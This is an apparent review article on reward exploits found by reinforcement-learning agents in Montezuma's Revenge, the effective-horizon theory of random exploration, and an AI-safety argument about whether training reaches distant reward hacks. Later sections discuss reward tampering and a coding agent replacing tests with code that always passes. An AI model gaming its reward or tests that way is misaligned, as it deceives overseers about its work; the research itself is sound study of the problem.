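Salimans and Chen saw this freedom as an advantage over imitation because it lets an agent find "new and exciting solutions" that the demonstrator had not considered. They kept the key in their result, but it cannot have added much. A key is worth 100 points and the door it opens 300, while the total gain over the recording was 3,000.

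This may not have been an exploit, since the game's programmer may have meant keys to return. Some of GowU's trained agents also learned to wait for the key to reappear. The recording made the returned key easier to find, because the agent started from the human's saved positions and had to vary a known route only slightly to come across it. An agent starting from the opening screen would first have had to find its own way through the earlier rooms.

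### Scores above 800,000

Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś (2018), in *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge*, trained a policy-gradient agent on its own play and on 14 expert games at the same time. Their agent always started from the opening screen and had no novelty bonus. Each update combined the usual policy-gradient step with a second one, which followed the gradient of

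(λ/k) · Σ Aᵢ · log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over k = 256 moves drawn from the expert games. Here aᵢ is the expert's move in state sᵢ. In the version that worked best, Aᵢ is the amount by which the expert's later reward exceeded the agent's own estimate for that state, or zero if it did not. The expert's moves therefore become more likely only where the expert did better than the agent expects to do. Once the agent expects to do as well, that pull disappears and it learns from its own play.

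With the best settings, the median of six runs produced a policy that averaged 27,052 points over 100 games and finished the first level in 60% of them. The expert games ended with that level, so the agent learned on its own whatever it did in the second.

In some games, the agents also triggered a bug that, as far as Garmulewicz and colleagues knew, nobody had reported. Scores in those games occasionally passed 100,000 points, and the best reached 804,900. The researchers posted a video of the bug and left those games out of the average. Adding one game of 804,900 points to 99 that averaged 27,052 would raise the mean to about 34,800.

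The agent found new behaviour only through the randomness of its own policy, with a small entropy bonus to preserve that randomness. Undirected exploration therefore found a very large exploit in Montezuma's Revenge, after expert games had taught the agent to get around the first level. No comparable exploit appears in the records of agents that had to learn the level by chance.

Discounting partly explains why an agent with access to hundreds of thousands of points used the bug only now and then. The best runs used a discount factor of 0.995. If a bug gave 1 point every 100 decisions forever, the whole stream would be worth 1/(1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), or about 2.5 points, at the moment of the first reward. An unlimited supply is therefore worth only a few times as much as a single reward, and the agent has to weigh it against the ordinary rewards it would give up. Rare actions also become more common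 only slowly under policy-gradient training, which probably contributed.

### The treasure room curse

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where the player collects gems worth 1,000 points each until the game moves him to the next level. A particular sequence of actions prevents that move, so the player stays in the room indefinitely and gems keep appearing. Go-Explore found this bug in 2018 or early 2019, but players already knew about it. Ecoffet and colleagues took its name, the "treasure room curse", from a published list of oddities in Atari games.

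The search with simple cells ran 100 times, for 1.2 billion frames each time. It finished the first level in 57 runs and the second level in one. In 51 of those 57 runs, the highest-scoring route used the curse.

The archive's rules probably strengthened the attraction. When a higher-scoring route replaces a stored one, the program resets two counters, which track how many times it has started from that cell in total and since last finding something new. High counts normally make the program choose other cells, but every gem in the cursed room gives a higher-scoring route to the same few cells, so these two counters keep returning to zero. Only the third counter, which records visits, keeps rising and pushing the search elsewhere.

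To keep the bug from inflating scores, Ecoffet and colleagues filtered the routes before training any network. They discarded every route whose level was below the highest level in that run's archive. The filter works because a player under the curse can never leave the treasure room, so a route that reached a new level cannot have triggered the curse on the previous level. The networks trained on the remaining routes averaged 43,763 points. The search had averaged 57,439, but that figure probably still includes cursed gems.

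The search with hand-made cells was much less prone to exploiting the bug. All 50 runs finished at least seven levels, and none of the highest-scoring routes used the curse. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that this version was more likely to start from cells in the highest level reached so far, so it spent less time in old treasure rooms. The simple cells contained no level number, so the search that used them could not distinguish progress from collecting gems.

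### Dying as a short cut

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues described losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge as a strict waste of time, because the game puts the player's character back where he entered the room. Two years later, an agent trained with the version of Go-Explore that returns to its cells by playing the game learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards and to get back to a room's entrance faster than it could walk.

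Losing a life doesn't reduce the score, and the agent earned a small reward for each cell it reached along its route, so it gained from dying whenever that got it to the next cell faster. Almost anywhere in the game, Joe is only a few moves from a fatal fall or a monster, so this exploit is within easy reach. However, the only agent on record as using it had learned to travel to particular places.

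The trick caused a problem because of a separate bug in the emulator. In the emulated version of Montezuma's Revenge, unlike the original game, a player on the last life cannot advance to the next level. The agent often reached the treasure room on its last life and got stuck there. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ended each episode at the first death for this version of the agent.

They had treated the same behaviour differently in Pitfall!, where a player who enters a room from the right and soon dies reappears on the left, past any hazards in the middle. In 2019 they noted that this worked as a form of teleportation, and they deliberately let the search continue after a death to make use of it.

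### A scoring bug that counted as a death

Mhammedi and Cohan encountered another scoring bug in Montezuma's Revenge in 2026, during their GowU search. They handled it by treating any particle that triggered the bug as dead.

Mhammedi and Cohan needed such a rule because of how they select winners. Score counts before unfamiliarity, so a particle that had just earned a few points from a bug would win outright. Its own group and then the other groups would move to its position, and the whole population of 128 could end up there.

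With the new rule, a particle that triggers the bug restarts from another particle's position. The framework allows this because users may define failure more strictly than the game does. Mhammedi and Cohan present the option as a way to make the search more efficient, for instance by ending an attempt when a simulated robot has flipped onto its back.

### What the researchers removed

The table lists the exploits recorded in Montezuma's Revenge.

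| Exploit | Method that found it | Help it had | Payoff | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key that reappears | Backward training with PPO (Salimans and Chen) | One human recording; resets | Part of a 3,000-point gain over the recording | Kept it |
| Unreported scoring bug | Policy gradient with an expert term (Garmulewicz and colleagues) | 14 expert games covering the first level | Up to 804,900 points in one game | Left those games out of the average |
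| Treasure room curse | Go-Explore with simple cells (Ecoffet and colleagues) | Archive; resets; deterministic emulator | 1,000 points per gem, without limit | Discarded the routes before training |
| Dying as a short cut | Go-Explore with a trained return policy (Ecoffet and colleagues) | Archive; hand-made cells | Time saved | Ended the episode at the first death |
| Newly found scoring bug | GowU (Mhammedi and Cohan) | Resets; ranking by score and unfamiliarity | Extra points | Counted triggering it as a death |

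Researchers intervened by hand in four of the five cases and disclosed what they had done. This was reasonable because they wanted to measure exploration, and a score from an endless supply of gems mostly measures how long the test lasts. But the headline scores no longer show how strongly the agents tended to exploit the bugs, and some remedies hide more of this than others.

Filtering the routes after the search, as in 2019, produces a count, and 51 out of 57 is the only such rate published for these exploits. Leaving games out of an average changes the reported score but not the agent, which had presumably learned from the bug's points throughout training. Counting the bug as a death hides the most, because the search turns away from the bug each time, so the results don't show how far it would have gone.

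Even large scores can be overlooked when they are reported separately from a paper's official average. The score counter in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over at a million points, and the emulator treats this as a loss of a million. Ecoffet and colleagues fixed this in 2021 and remarked that no previous work had scored anywhere near enough to trigger it. But three years earlier, Garmulewicz and colleagues had reported a game of 804,900 points as a maximum, separate from their official average of 27,052.

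An exploit that depends on exact timing may be lost between the search and the finished agent, even if no one chooses to remove it. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot that must cross a busy highway and could take a longer way over a bridge. In a deterministic simulator with saved states, the search will eventually find a lucky dash between the cars, which replaces the bridge route because it is shorter. No policy can repeat the dash once the traffic varies, so training on it fails.

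### Whether bugs and treasures lay behind the same barrier

On one reading of this history, the exploits in Montezuma's Revenge were hard to find for the same reason as the treasures. An agent had to reach the treasure room to discover the curse in it, and whatever got it to the room also got it to the curse. The treasure room curse is the best test of this reading, because its location is known and Ecoffet and colleagues counted how often it appeared.

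Of the 100 searches, 57 reached the treasure room at the end of the first level, and at least 51 of those went on to find the curse. If the curse had been as hard to find from the treasure room as the treasure room was from the start, about 32 of the 57 would have found it. Almost all of the difficulty therefore lay in the intended route. By 2019, no agent without exploration bonuses had finished the level, even after 22 billion frames.

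An agent can reach the treasure room and still not find the curse. RND finished the first level in about 10% of its runs, and the highest score that Ecoffet and colleagues cite for any novelty-bonus agent is 17,500, which is too low to suggest a long stay among the 1,000-point gems. Go-Explore could restart from the treasure room as often as its rules allowed and try 100 random actions each time. An agent without saved states must play the whole level to get there, so it has few chances to try anything unusual, and by then its trained policy is fairly predictable. The curse was probably much harder for such an agent to find.

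The runs with hand-made cells are also evidence against the simplest version of this reading. Each run passed through at least seven treasure rooms, and its best route avoided the curse every time. Getting past the barrier gave the search access to the bug, but whether it stayed there depended on the rule for choosing where to continue.

The test is inconclusive for the 804,900-point bug. Garmulewicz and colleagues' agent finished the first level in most games but hit the bug in only some, which would fit an exploit that needs a further, fairly unusual sequence of actions. Without knowing the bug's location, nobody can say how far it was from the expert games.

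An exploit can be hard to reach even in a game where intended rewards come often. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter reported in 2018 that evolutionary search, which randomly alters a network's weights and keeps the versions that score best, had found a bug in Q\*bert worth nearly a million points.

The reading therefore holds for bugs at the far end of an intended route, such as the curse, but not for Atari exploits in general. Agents needed no help to find several of them, and the one in Q\*bert did not lie beyond a distant treasure.

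### Gaps in the record

Researchers mostly notice and record the dramatic exploits. An 800,000-point game stands out against an average of 27,052, and an agent that keeps reaching the treasure room with no lives left gives researchers a reason to watch the video. They would mistake a trick that added a few hundred points to a normal game for good play.

The scores in the 2021 Go-Explore paper suggest how much may have gone unexamined. With simple cells, the search found routes that beat the average human on all 55 games it tried. On at least seven of them, including Frostbite, Road Runner and Q\*bert, the best route scored between 998,000 and a million. Earlier agents had scored 10,003 on Frostbite and 67,962 on Road Runner, and the average human scores 4,335 and 7,845. The totals probably stop just short of a million because the games' counters have six digits, and the search would keep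 a game that ended just before the counter turned over. Some of these routes may be patient, ordinary play helped by saved states, and others may rely on bugs. Ecoffet and colleagues trained no agents on most of these games, because existing methods already played them well, and they report the scores without explaining how each route earned its points.

Garmulewicz and colleagues described their bug as "unreported" in 2018, which does not mean that nobody had found it before. The list naming the treasure room curse was in circulation that year. The two could be the same bug, since both produce enormous scores in the same game, but neither paper identifies them as the same. People have played Montezuma's Revenge since 1984, and what they found may survive only in magazines, on fan sites or in memory. A bug being new to a research group shows that the agent was not copying a known trick from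 its training data, but not that human players couldn't have found it.

The last weakness is that nearly all the distant exploits come from one game, Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers chose it as their test of exploration, gave it the most computing time and watched the most videos of it, so they were likely to find more of its bugs. The five cases in the table are also not independent. Two come from the same team's software, three involve resets, and all involve either expert play or a search that kept a record of its past. They show that agents brought deep into this game tend to find something its designers did not plan. Establishing how common such bugs are in other games, and how many an undirected agent would have found unaided, would take a deliberate search. The published papers report exploits only as a by-product of trying to raise the score.

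## Predicting when random exploration is enough

Agents that explore at random master many Atari games and fail almost completely on a few others. Worst-case theory does not explain the difference, because in the worst case random exploration takes exponentially long. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proposed the effective horizon, an estimate of how much random play an agent needs to find the best policy for a particular game.

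### Search depth and random rollouts

The definition comes from a simple learning algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It assumes a game without chance and settles one decision at a time:

1. From the current position, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play randomly to the end of the game, and do this m times. Each random ending is a rollout.
3. Average the reward for each sequence, and adopt the first action of the best one.
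4. Move on to the next decision, replaying the actions adopted so far, and repeat.

A game with A actions has A^k sequences of length k. If it lasts T decisions, GORP therefore plays T² · A^k · m decisions in total, which equals T² · A^H when

H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

In a game with four actions and ten decisions, if 16 rollouts after each single action are enough to reveal the best one, then k = 1 and m = 16. Since 16 = 4², H is 1 + 2 = 3, and GORP needs 10² × 4³ = 6,400 decisions of play. A lock that pays 1 point for one exact sequence of ten moves is much harder. Trying every sequence once means k = 10 and m = 1, so H = 10. Searching only one move deep saves nothing, because after the right first move, random play completes the other nine once in 4⁹ = 262,144 games. GORP would need roughly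 that many rollouts, so H would still be about 1 + 9 = 10. Opening the lock therefore takes about 10² × 4¹⁰, or 105 million, decisions.

The effective horizon can be short even when the reward comes late. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a game in which every right move is worth a point but the player receives all the points at the end. The effective horizon H grows only with the logarithm of the game's length, because a right first move raises the average score of random play by about a point, and a modest number of rollouts is enough to detect the difference.

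In Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon over the first 50 decisions is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula for a game of that size gives about 10²⁵ decisions of play, but PPO and DQN both solved it in fewer than 1.5 million.

### The 155 environments

To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues needed games small enough for a program to list every state, along with the reward and next state for every action. They built *BRIDGE*, a dataset of 155 such environments. It contains 67 shortened Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen arcade games, and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds, in which an agent walks around a grid and opens doors. All are deterministic and last between 10 and 200 decisions, and the largest have tens of millions of states. In most of the Atari games, a decision lasts 30 frames, or half a second, and the game ends when the player loses a life.

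A program can use a complete table to calculate the best possible return and the average return of purely random play after each action in each state. In 104 of the 155 environments, a player who always took the action with the highest random-play average would play perfectly. Random play misses most of its chances, but it still tends to earn more from a good position than from a bad one.

PPO found the best policy within 5 million decisions in 95 environments. It succeeded in 80 of the 104 environments where the best action had the highest random-play average, and in only 15 of the other 51. The 24 failures in the first group show why the formula needs m as well as k. In the ten-move lock, the right first move has the highest random-play average, but that average is only 1/262,144 of a point, so an agent would need to play an enormous number of games to notice it.

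Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the effective horizon with older measures of difficulty. In the table, correlation measures how closely the predicted order of training times matches the actual order in the environments that the agent solved, with 1 meaning the same order. Accuracy is the share of environments that a cut-off on the measure correctly sorts into solved and unsolved.

| Measure | What it reflects | PPO, correlation | PPO, accuracy | DQN, correlation | DQN, accuracy |
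|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 63% | 0.15 | 76% |
| Covering length | Random games needed to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 72% | 0.27 | 85% |
| Planning window | Search depth needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 75% | 0.58 | 85% |
| Directed-exploration bound | States × actions × decisions | 0.26 | 67% | 0.31 | 77% |
| Effective horizon | Search depth plus rollouts | 0.81 | 86% | 0.74 | 86% |
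| The other agent | DQN's results for PPO, and PPO's for DQN | 0.77 | 85% | 0.77 | 99% |

The effective horizon predicted whether PPO would succeed clearly better than the older measures did, and about as well as DQN's results did. For predicting DQN's success, it was only one percentage point better than the older measures. DQN solved 117 of the environments, so always guessing "solved" would have been right 75% of the time. The team also chose each cut-off to fit the same environments it was sorting, which makes every measure look more accurate than it would on new ones. The predicted training time was typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

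#### Six seconds of Montezuma's Revenge

The dataset includes a version of Montezuma's Revenge that lasts 15 decisions of 24 frames each, or about six seconds. Episodes of 10 decisions were too short to reach a reward, and episodes of 20 produced too many states to list. With 18 actions, the effective horizon is at most 8.2. The corresponding upper bound on the number of decisions GORP plays is 15² × 18^8.2, or about 4 trillion.

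The upper limit on decisions is far lower for a directed explorer. R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) assumes that any action it has not yet tried in a state gives the highest possible reward. In a deterministic game, it needs at most one game for each pair of state and action. The shortened Montezuma's Revenge has about 8,470 states, so R-MAX would need at most 8,470 × 18 × 15, or 2.3 million, decisions. However, it has to recognise every state exactly, which is impractical with the screens of a full game.

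Random exploration can also have the smaller bound on sample complexity. If every sequence of moves leads to a different state but each correct move earns a point, R-MAX's bound grows exponentially with the game's length, while GORP never needs to visit most of the states.

### Games with chance

GORP returns to a position by replaying the same actions, which fails under sticky actions. With sticky actions added, it solved only 26 of the 155 environments. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a replacement called SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). For each decision i, SQIRL plays many games, following the policy learned so far up to that decision and then acting at random. A neural network then learns to predict the return from the screen and the action. If k is more than 1, SQIRL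 carries the predictions back over k − 1 decisions with updates like DQN's. The policy for decision i takes the action with the highest prediction, and SQIRL moves on to the next decision.

The effective horizon becomes

H = k + log_A(1/Δ²),

where returns lie between 0 and 1, and Δ is the smallest lead that the best action has over the next best in any state, judged by random play and a search k decisions deep. With four actions, k = 1 and a lead of 0.25, 1/Δ² is 16 and H is 3, as in the earlier example. Halving the lead to 0.125 raises H to 4, because telling two close averages apart takes four times as many games.

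SQIRL explores purely at random and then learns from the results. With sticky actions, it solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. On six full-length Atari games, it scored higher than both in three and lower than both in two. Random exploration followed by learning is therefore enough for much of what PPO and DQN achieve.

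SQIRL had an advantage in tuning, because Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the best k and m for each environment but tuned PPO and DQN only lightly. SQIRL also failed in 15% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, which suggests that those two algorithms benefit from something the theory leaves out.

### Tests on harder games

If the effective horizon captures what makes a game hard, agents should struggle in games with long effective horizons, even when those games look easy in other respects. *The Effective Horizon Challenge* (Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 43 such environments, which have small state spaces, short episodes, no randomness, and extra rewards to guide the agent. PPO found the best policy in 8 of them (19%) and DQN in 12 (28%), compared with 61% and 75% in the original dataset.

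The result makes it less likely that the earlier correlations arose only because games with long effective horizons also tended to be large or have sparse rewards. The measure is still not an exact test, since the agents solved some of the environments. The result also suggests that success on the usual benchmarks is weak evidence of success at harder exploration, because many of those benchmarks have short effective horizons.

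All three studies come from overlapping teams. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025), by a different group, suggests a theoretical reason for the pattern, which is that deep reinforcement learning approximates a simple kind of policy that chooses actions by predicting which ones go with success. In 140 randomly chosen environments, its measure of how inconsistent such a policy is rose with the estimated effective horizon. The environments had only 4 to 122 states, so this is weak evidence about Atari games.

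### Which exploits random play should reach

The formula for the effective horizon uses rewards regardless of what the designers intended, so it applies equally to intended rewards and to points gained by exploiting a bug. The tables in the 2023 dataset list every reachable state, so the best return in each environment already includes any points a bug could yield within the time limit. In the 95 environments that PPO solved, no undiscovered exploit could therefore have scored higher. Laidlaw and colleagues did not examine whether any of the best policies relied on a bug, and a limit of 10 to 200 decisions leaves little room for bugs that take many decisions to reach.

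For games with a single goal, they proved a limit that also suits a single exploit:

H ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2T) / p).

Here p is the lowest chance that random play reaches the goal from any point where the goal is still reachable. GORP's total play is at most T² · A · ln(2T)/p. This limit is inversely proportional to p, like the time a policy-gradient agent needs to learn a rare action.

A bigger payoff does not make an exploit easier to find. If the ten-move lock paid a million points, the right first move would be worth an average of 3.8 points to a random player, but the agent would still see only zeros until one of its rollouts opened the lock. After that, the payoff determines whether the exploit outweighs ordinary rewards.

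Ordinary rewards near the start can hide an exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with a decoy. In the lock, it would be a different first move that gives 0.75 points at once and nothing afterwards. The full sequence gives 1 point, but its first move is worth only 1/262,144 of a point on average to a random player. More rollouts only make GORP more likely to choose the decoy. Searching nine moves deep raises the right first move's value to 0.25, still below the decoy's 0.75, so GORP has to search all ten. If the prize were a million points, the right first move would average 3.8 points and beat the decoy after enough rollouts. An agent that keeps only the sign of each reward would lose that advantage.

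Rewards along the way make random exploration easier. If the lock also gave a point after the fifth right move, H would fall from 10 to 5, and the play needed would drop from 105 million decisions to about 100,000. An undirected agent should therefore find exploits that random play often triggers, and those that lie a few moves past an ordinary reward. It should miss an equally deep exploit if ordinary rewards lead away from it.

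### Unknown games and trained policies

Calculating the effective horizon requires the complete table of a game, and no such table exists for a full-length Atari game. Laidlaw and colleagues excluded any game with more than 100 million states from the calculation. They instead ran GORP on deterministic versions of seven full-length games, where it beat both PPO and DQN in two and one of them in three more. These wins are evidence that random exploration is enough for those games, but getting that evidence required playing them, so it doesn't show that the result could have been predicted in advance.

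The same problem is worse for an exploit that nobody knows about, because nobody can calculate its p. Sampling random games can give only an upper limit. If an exploit appears in none of 10,000 random games, its chance of appearing in a random game is probably below 3 in 10,000, but an agent that plays millions of games might still find it.

The effective horizon, H, also measures the difficulty of finding the best possible policy, and an agent can play very well without finding it. For Breakout, the upper bound on H rises from 4.1 for a game of 10 decisions to 17.3 for 50 and 114.9 for 200, yet DQN plays the full game far better than most people. Some of this gap comes from generalisation, in which an agent applies what it learned in one state to similar states. In a 30-decision version of Pong, the effective horizon implies that learning takes about 5 billion decisions, and GORP took more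 than 80 million. PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000, probably because an agent that has learned to hit the ball once can do it again in the next rally, while GORP learns each decision separately.

When training starts from a policy that already has skills, the effective horizon has to be calculated with that policy instead of the random player, which the definition allows. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in 82 environments, starting PPO from policies that had learned from human play on Atari or from other Procgen levels. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how much starting from these policies changed training time.

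Starting skills can also make some behaviour harder to find. For a simplified policy-gradient algorithm, the upper limit on how much play is needed includes an extra factor equal to the largest value of 1/(A · π(a | s)), the ratio of an action's probability under a uniform random choice to its probability under the starting policy. If a policy with four actions gives one of them a probability of 0.00025 in some state, the factor is at least 1,000. To avoid such small probabilities, the team trained its starting policies with an entropy bonus.

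The starting policy therefore brings some exploits closer and pushes others further away, depending on which actions it favours.

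## The argument that distant exploits go unfound

Agents that explored only at random from the opening screen of Montezuma's Revenge never reached the first treasure room, so they had no chance to trigger the bug in it. Some AI safety researchers make a wider claim along these lines about any system that learns by policy gradient. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A policy gradient strengthens only behaviour that the agent has sampled.
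2. Undirected sampling almost never produces distant behaviour.
3. The exploits that would matter most are distant.
4. Real training explores without direction.

If all four hold, training will not teach a system the exploits that matter most, however much reward they would give. A bug worth a million points has no effect on the gradient until the agent has triggered it once. The comparison with Montezuma's Revenge is an inference from the game's history. Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes, two researchers who accept parts of the argument, use other examples.

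### Who holds which part

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner argued that reward in policy-gradient methods only strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded actions. This challenges the common assumption that a system trained on reward will come to pursue reward.

Theorems that guarantee optimal behaviour assume that the agent keeps trying every action. An AI that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself, so Turner expects real systems to leave many actions untried, including tampering with their own reward signal.

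Later that year, Turner used AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, to illustrate that a large payoff does not imply that a path to it exists. Suppose that 300 exact actions in a row would trigger a glitch worth a million points. Training adjusts AlphaStar only on the games it has played, and in any realistic amount of training, none of them would contain the glitch. Turner made the same point about evolution. Wolves with sniper rifles would leave more offspring, but no series of mutations leads from a wolf to a rifle.

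Turner therefore supports the claims about sampled behaviour and long, exact sequences. He expects limited exploration for a different reason, that trying everything would be dangerous whether or not the method directs its exploration.

Byrnes, who studies how brain-like learning systems acquire their goals, proposed in the same discussion that an agent might limit its own exploration, as he does when he avoids cocaine because he knows it would addict him. Developers could keep a young AI away from chances to tamper with its reward until it understood them well enough to avoid them on purpose. Byrnes was willing to call this "incomplete exploration". It depends on foresight instead of distance, so it could keep an agent from an exploit one step away.

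In 2025, Byrnes criticised a proposal by the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton to build agents that learn mainly from their own experience. He argued that sufficiently capable agents of this kind would find harmful ways to earn reward, and that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that prevents this. He accepts that an agent learns from a reward only after receiving it. But these agents would plan with a learned model of the world, so he thinks they need not stumble on a strategy before using it.

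### What limited reach can guarantee

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The definition compares the true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy reward, which the agent trains on. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

Suppose an agent can reach only three policies, with proxy returns of 1, 2 and 3 and true returns of 1, 2 and 2. Moving to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return, so the proxy is unhackable. Adding an exploit with a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 0 makes the proxy hackable, although an agent that could never reach the exploit would be as safe as before.

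Skalse and colleagues proved that such non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist when the set of policies is finite. They almost never exist over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. In that case, unless the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, it is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so using the exploit even rarely raises the proxy return a little and lowers the true return a little. In the example, an agent that follows the first policy 999 times in 1,000 and the exploit once has a proxy return of 1.009 and a true return of 0.999.

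A neural-network policy usually gives every action some probability, so distance can make finding an exploit improbable but not impossible. How much protection distance gives depends on how the probability of finding the exploit changes during training.

### Behaviour the agent never sampled

A policy gradient update also changes the probability of actions the agent has not taken. The same network weights determine the agent's choices in every state, so an update based on one room alters its behaviour in others. Suppose an exploit in a distant room requires three moves in a row, and the policy gives each move a probability of 1%. The agent would trigger the exploit about once in a million visits. If the same three moves earn ordinary points in an early room, the agent may learn to make each one there 90% of the time. If this behaviour carries over fully to the distant room, the agent triggers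 the exploit on about 73% of visits.

Such transfer does occur in Atari games, as Wayfarer's manoeuvres in Montezuma's Revenge showed, although that agent was value-based.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the agent still had to earn a reward for the manoeuvre somewhere. Generalisation gives little help in finding a glitch that depends on a meaningless series of button presses, because the series resembles nothing that has been rewarded before. This reply works well for glitches in old games but less well for exploits made of ordinary skills. An agent that has learned to search files, edit them and run programs already has the skills to change the file that records its score.

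An agent that plans can reach an exploit it has never tried if the exploit brings about something it already values. Byrnes describes an agent that earns reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. Its value function, which estimates how good a situation is, comes to rate a pressed button highly, so the agent may plan to seize control of the button even though it has never done so. But it will not necessarily want to open the wall and short the wire behind the button, because it has never received reward that way and its value function has not learned to rate it highly. Exploits that bypass everything the agent values still depend on a first trial.

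An agent may also first carry out an exploit after training has finished. Training would never have reinforced the exploit, but that would be little reassurance.

### How skill shortens the distance

In a hypothetical level, the ordinary route takes 18 decisions and ends at a door. If the player then makes two odd moves, turning away from the door and jumping at the wall, a bug awards points. The exploit is 20 decisions away for a novice, who would trigger it about once in 3.5 billion attempts, given the one in three chance per decision used earlier.

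An expert that makes each of the 18 ordinary moves with a probability of 99% reaches the door in 83% of attempts. It is then only two odd moves from the exploit. If it makes each of those 1% of the time, it triggers the bug once in about 12,000 attempts. In 2.5 million attempts, the novice can expect 0.0007 successes and the expert about 200.

The same calculation applies to Turner's 300-action glitch. If a strong player would make every action in the sequence anyway, an agent that makes each of them 90% of the time completes the sequence about once in 53 trillion games. At 99%, it does so about once in 20 games.

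The best reply is that training also makes an agent more predictable. Suppose the expert makes each odd move only once in 10,000 decisions. It then triggers the bug once in 120 million attempts, so it will probably not find it in 2.5 million. It is still far more likely than the novice to find the bug, unless it makes each odd move less than about once in 54,000 decisions.

Skill makes an exploit easier to reach only if it lies near the route the agent has learned. The treasure room curse, which 51 of the 57 searches that reached the room found, is such an exploit, and the 804,900-point bug may be another. If a bug instead requires 20 unusual moves from the start, an expert that makes each of them 1% of the time triggers it once in 10^40 attempts, far less often than the novice.

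Important exploits need not be distant, either. Byrnes cites a coding agent that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests. The agent can replace the tests with code that always reports success, which may take a single edit. The best reply is that developers see such behaviour early and fix it, so the remaining exploits are mostly distant. If so, they are distant only from the agents developers have already examined, and a more skilled agent may be close to them.

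### Rare behaviour in large samples

If an agent triggers an exploit with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is close to 1 − e^(−pn) when p is small. The table gives this chance for four rates and three sample sizes.

| Chance per attempt | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 100 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
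| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

If an exploit appears with probability p on each attempt, a developer needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. More attempts can therefore make a rare behaviour almost certain to appear, but only if 3/p attempts are feasible. At the novice's rate of one in 3.5 billion, 100 million attempts give only a 2.8% chance.

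Developers can also get more samples by training several copies and keeping the best. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a high-reward exploit, the chance that at least one of 12 runs finds it is 46%, and choosing the highest score will tend to select that run. Turner pointed out that picking one run out of 12 applies at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of selection, which can make a trait at most 12 times as common.

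#### One success is not enough

An agent that triggers an exploit once has not yet learned it. PPO stops raising an action's probability once it has risen by about a fifth in one round of updates. Suppose an exploit depends on one action with a probability of one in a million, and each success raises that probability by a fifth. The first success takes a million attempts on average, the second about 833,000 and the third about 694,000. In total, the action takes about six million attempts to become common. This delay is proportional to 1/p, where p is the action's initial probability, as in the earlier calculation for exact gradients.

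The estimate assumes that training does not push the probability back down between successes. Turner suspected that as the agent settles on strategies that already work, the probability might fall so quickly that the agent would never find the glitch, however long it played. He had not checked the mathematics, but the two-action equation used earlier for rare rewards gives a way to do so.

Suppose the agent makes one attempt per unit of time and loses one point on average when it makes an odd move on the ordinary route. After t units, the probability of that move is roughly 1/t. The expected number of odd moves between units 1,000 and 1 million is then ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and it grows without limit as training continues, so the agent will eventually find an exploit that needs only that move. If the exploit needs two such moves at separate points on the route, its probability is about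 1/t², and the expected number of successes after unit 1,000 is 0.001, even if training never ends. Turner's suspicion is therefore right for exploits that need two or more such moves, but not for those that need one.

With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the probability of an odd move that lowers the return by D stops falling near e^(−D/τ). If τ = 0.01 and D = 0.05, that is 0.7%, so two such moves occur together about once in 22,000 attempts. If D = 1, it is e^(−100), and the bonus is practically no help in finding the exploit.

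#### Attempts after training

A system in use makes many more attempts than its developers can test. An exploit that occurs once in 10 million attempts has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a test of a million, but will occur about 100 times in a billion uses. The argument concerns what training reinforces, so it does not rule this out. If the system continues to learn while in use, those occurrences become training data.

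Byrnes notes that an agent that learns continuously becomes familiar with more and more things, because anything it tries becomes part of its experience. He makes exceptions for places the agent deliberately avoids and actions it cannot undo. An irreversible action can do its damage the first time, before any reward has reinforced it.

The best reply to the argument from large samples is that the probability of finding an exploit shrinks exponentially with its distance, while computing budgets grow by a limited factor. In the earlier example with a one in three chance per decision, ten times the samples extended an agent's reach by only about two decisions. This reply is strong as long as the agent's skill stays the same. But an agent that trains ten times as long usually becomes more skilled, and in the example of the door and the wall, skill removed 18 of the 20 decisions.

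### When developers search on purpose

Many Atari agents, including standard DQN and A3C, do explore without direction, as the argument requires. But when developers need an agent to learn a distant behaviour, they add demonstrations, novelty bonuses, intermediate rewards or an archive of visited states, and each of these can also make distant exploits easier to find.

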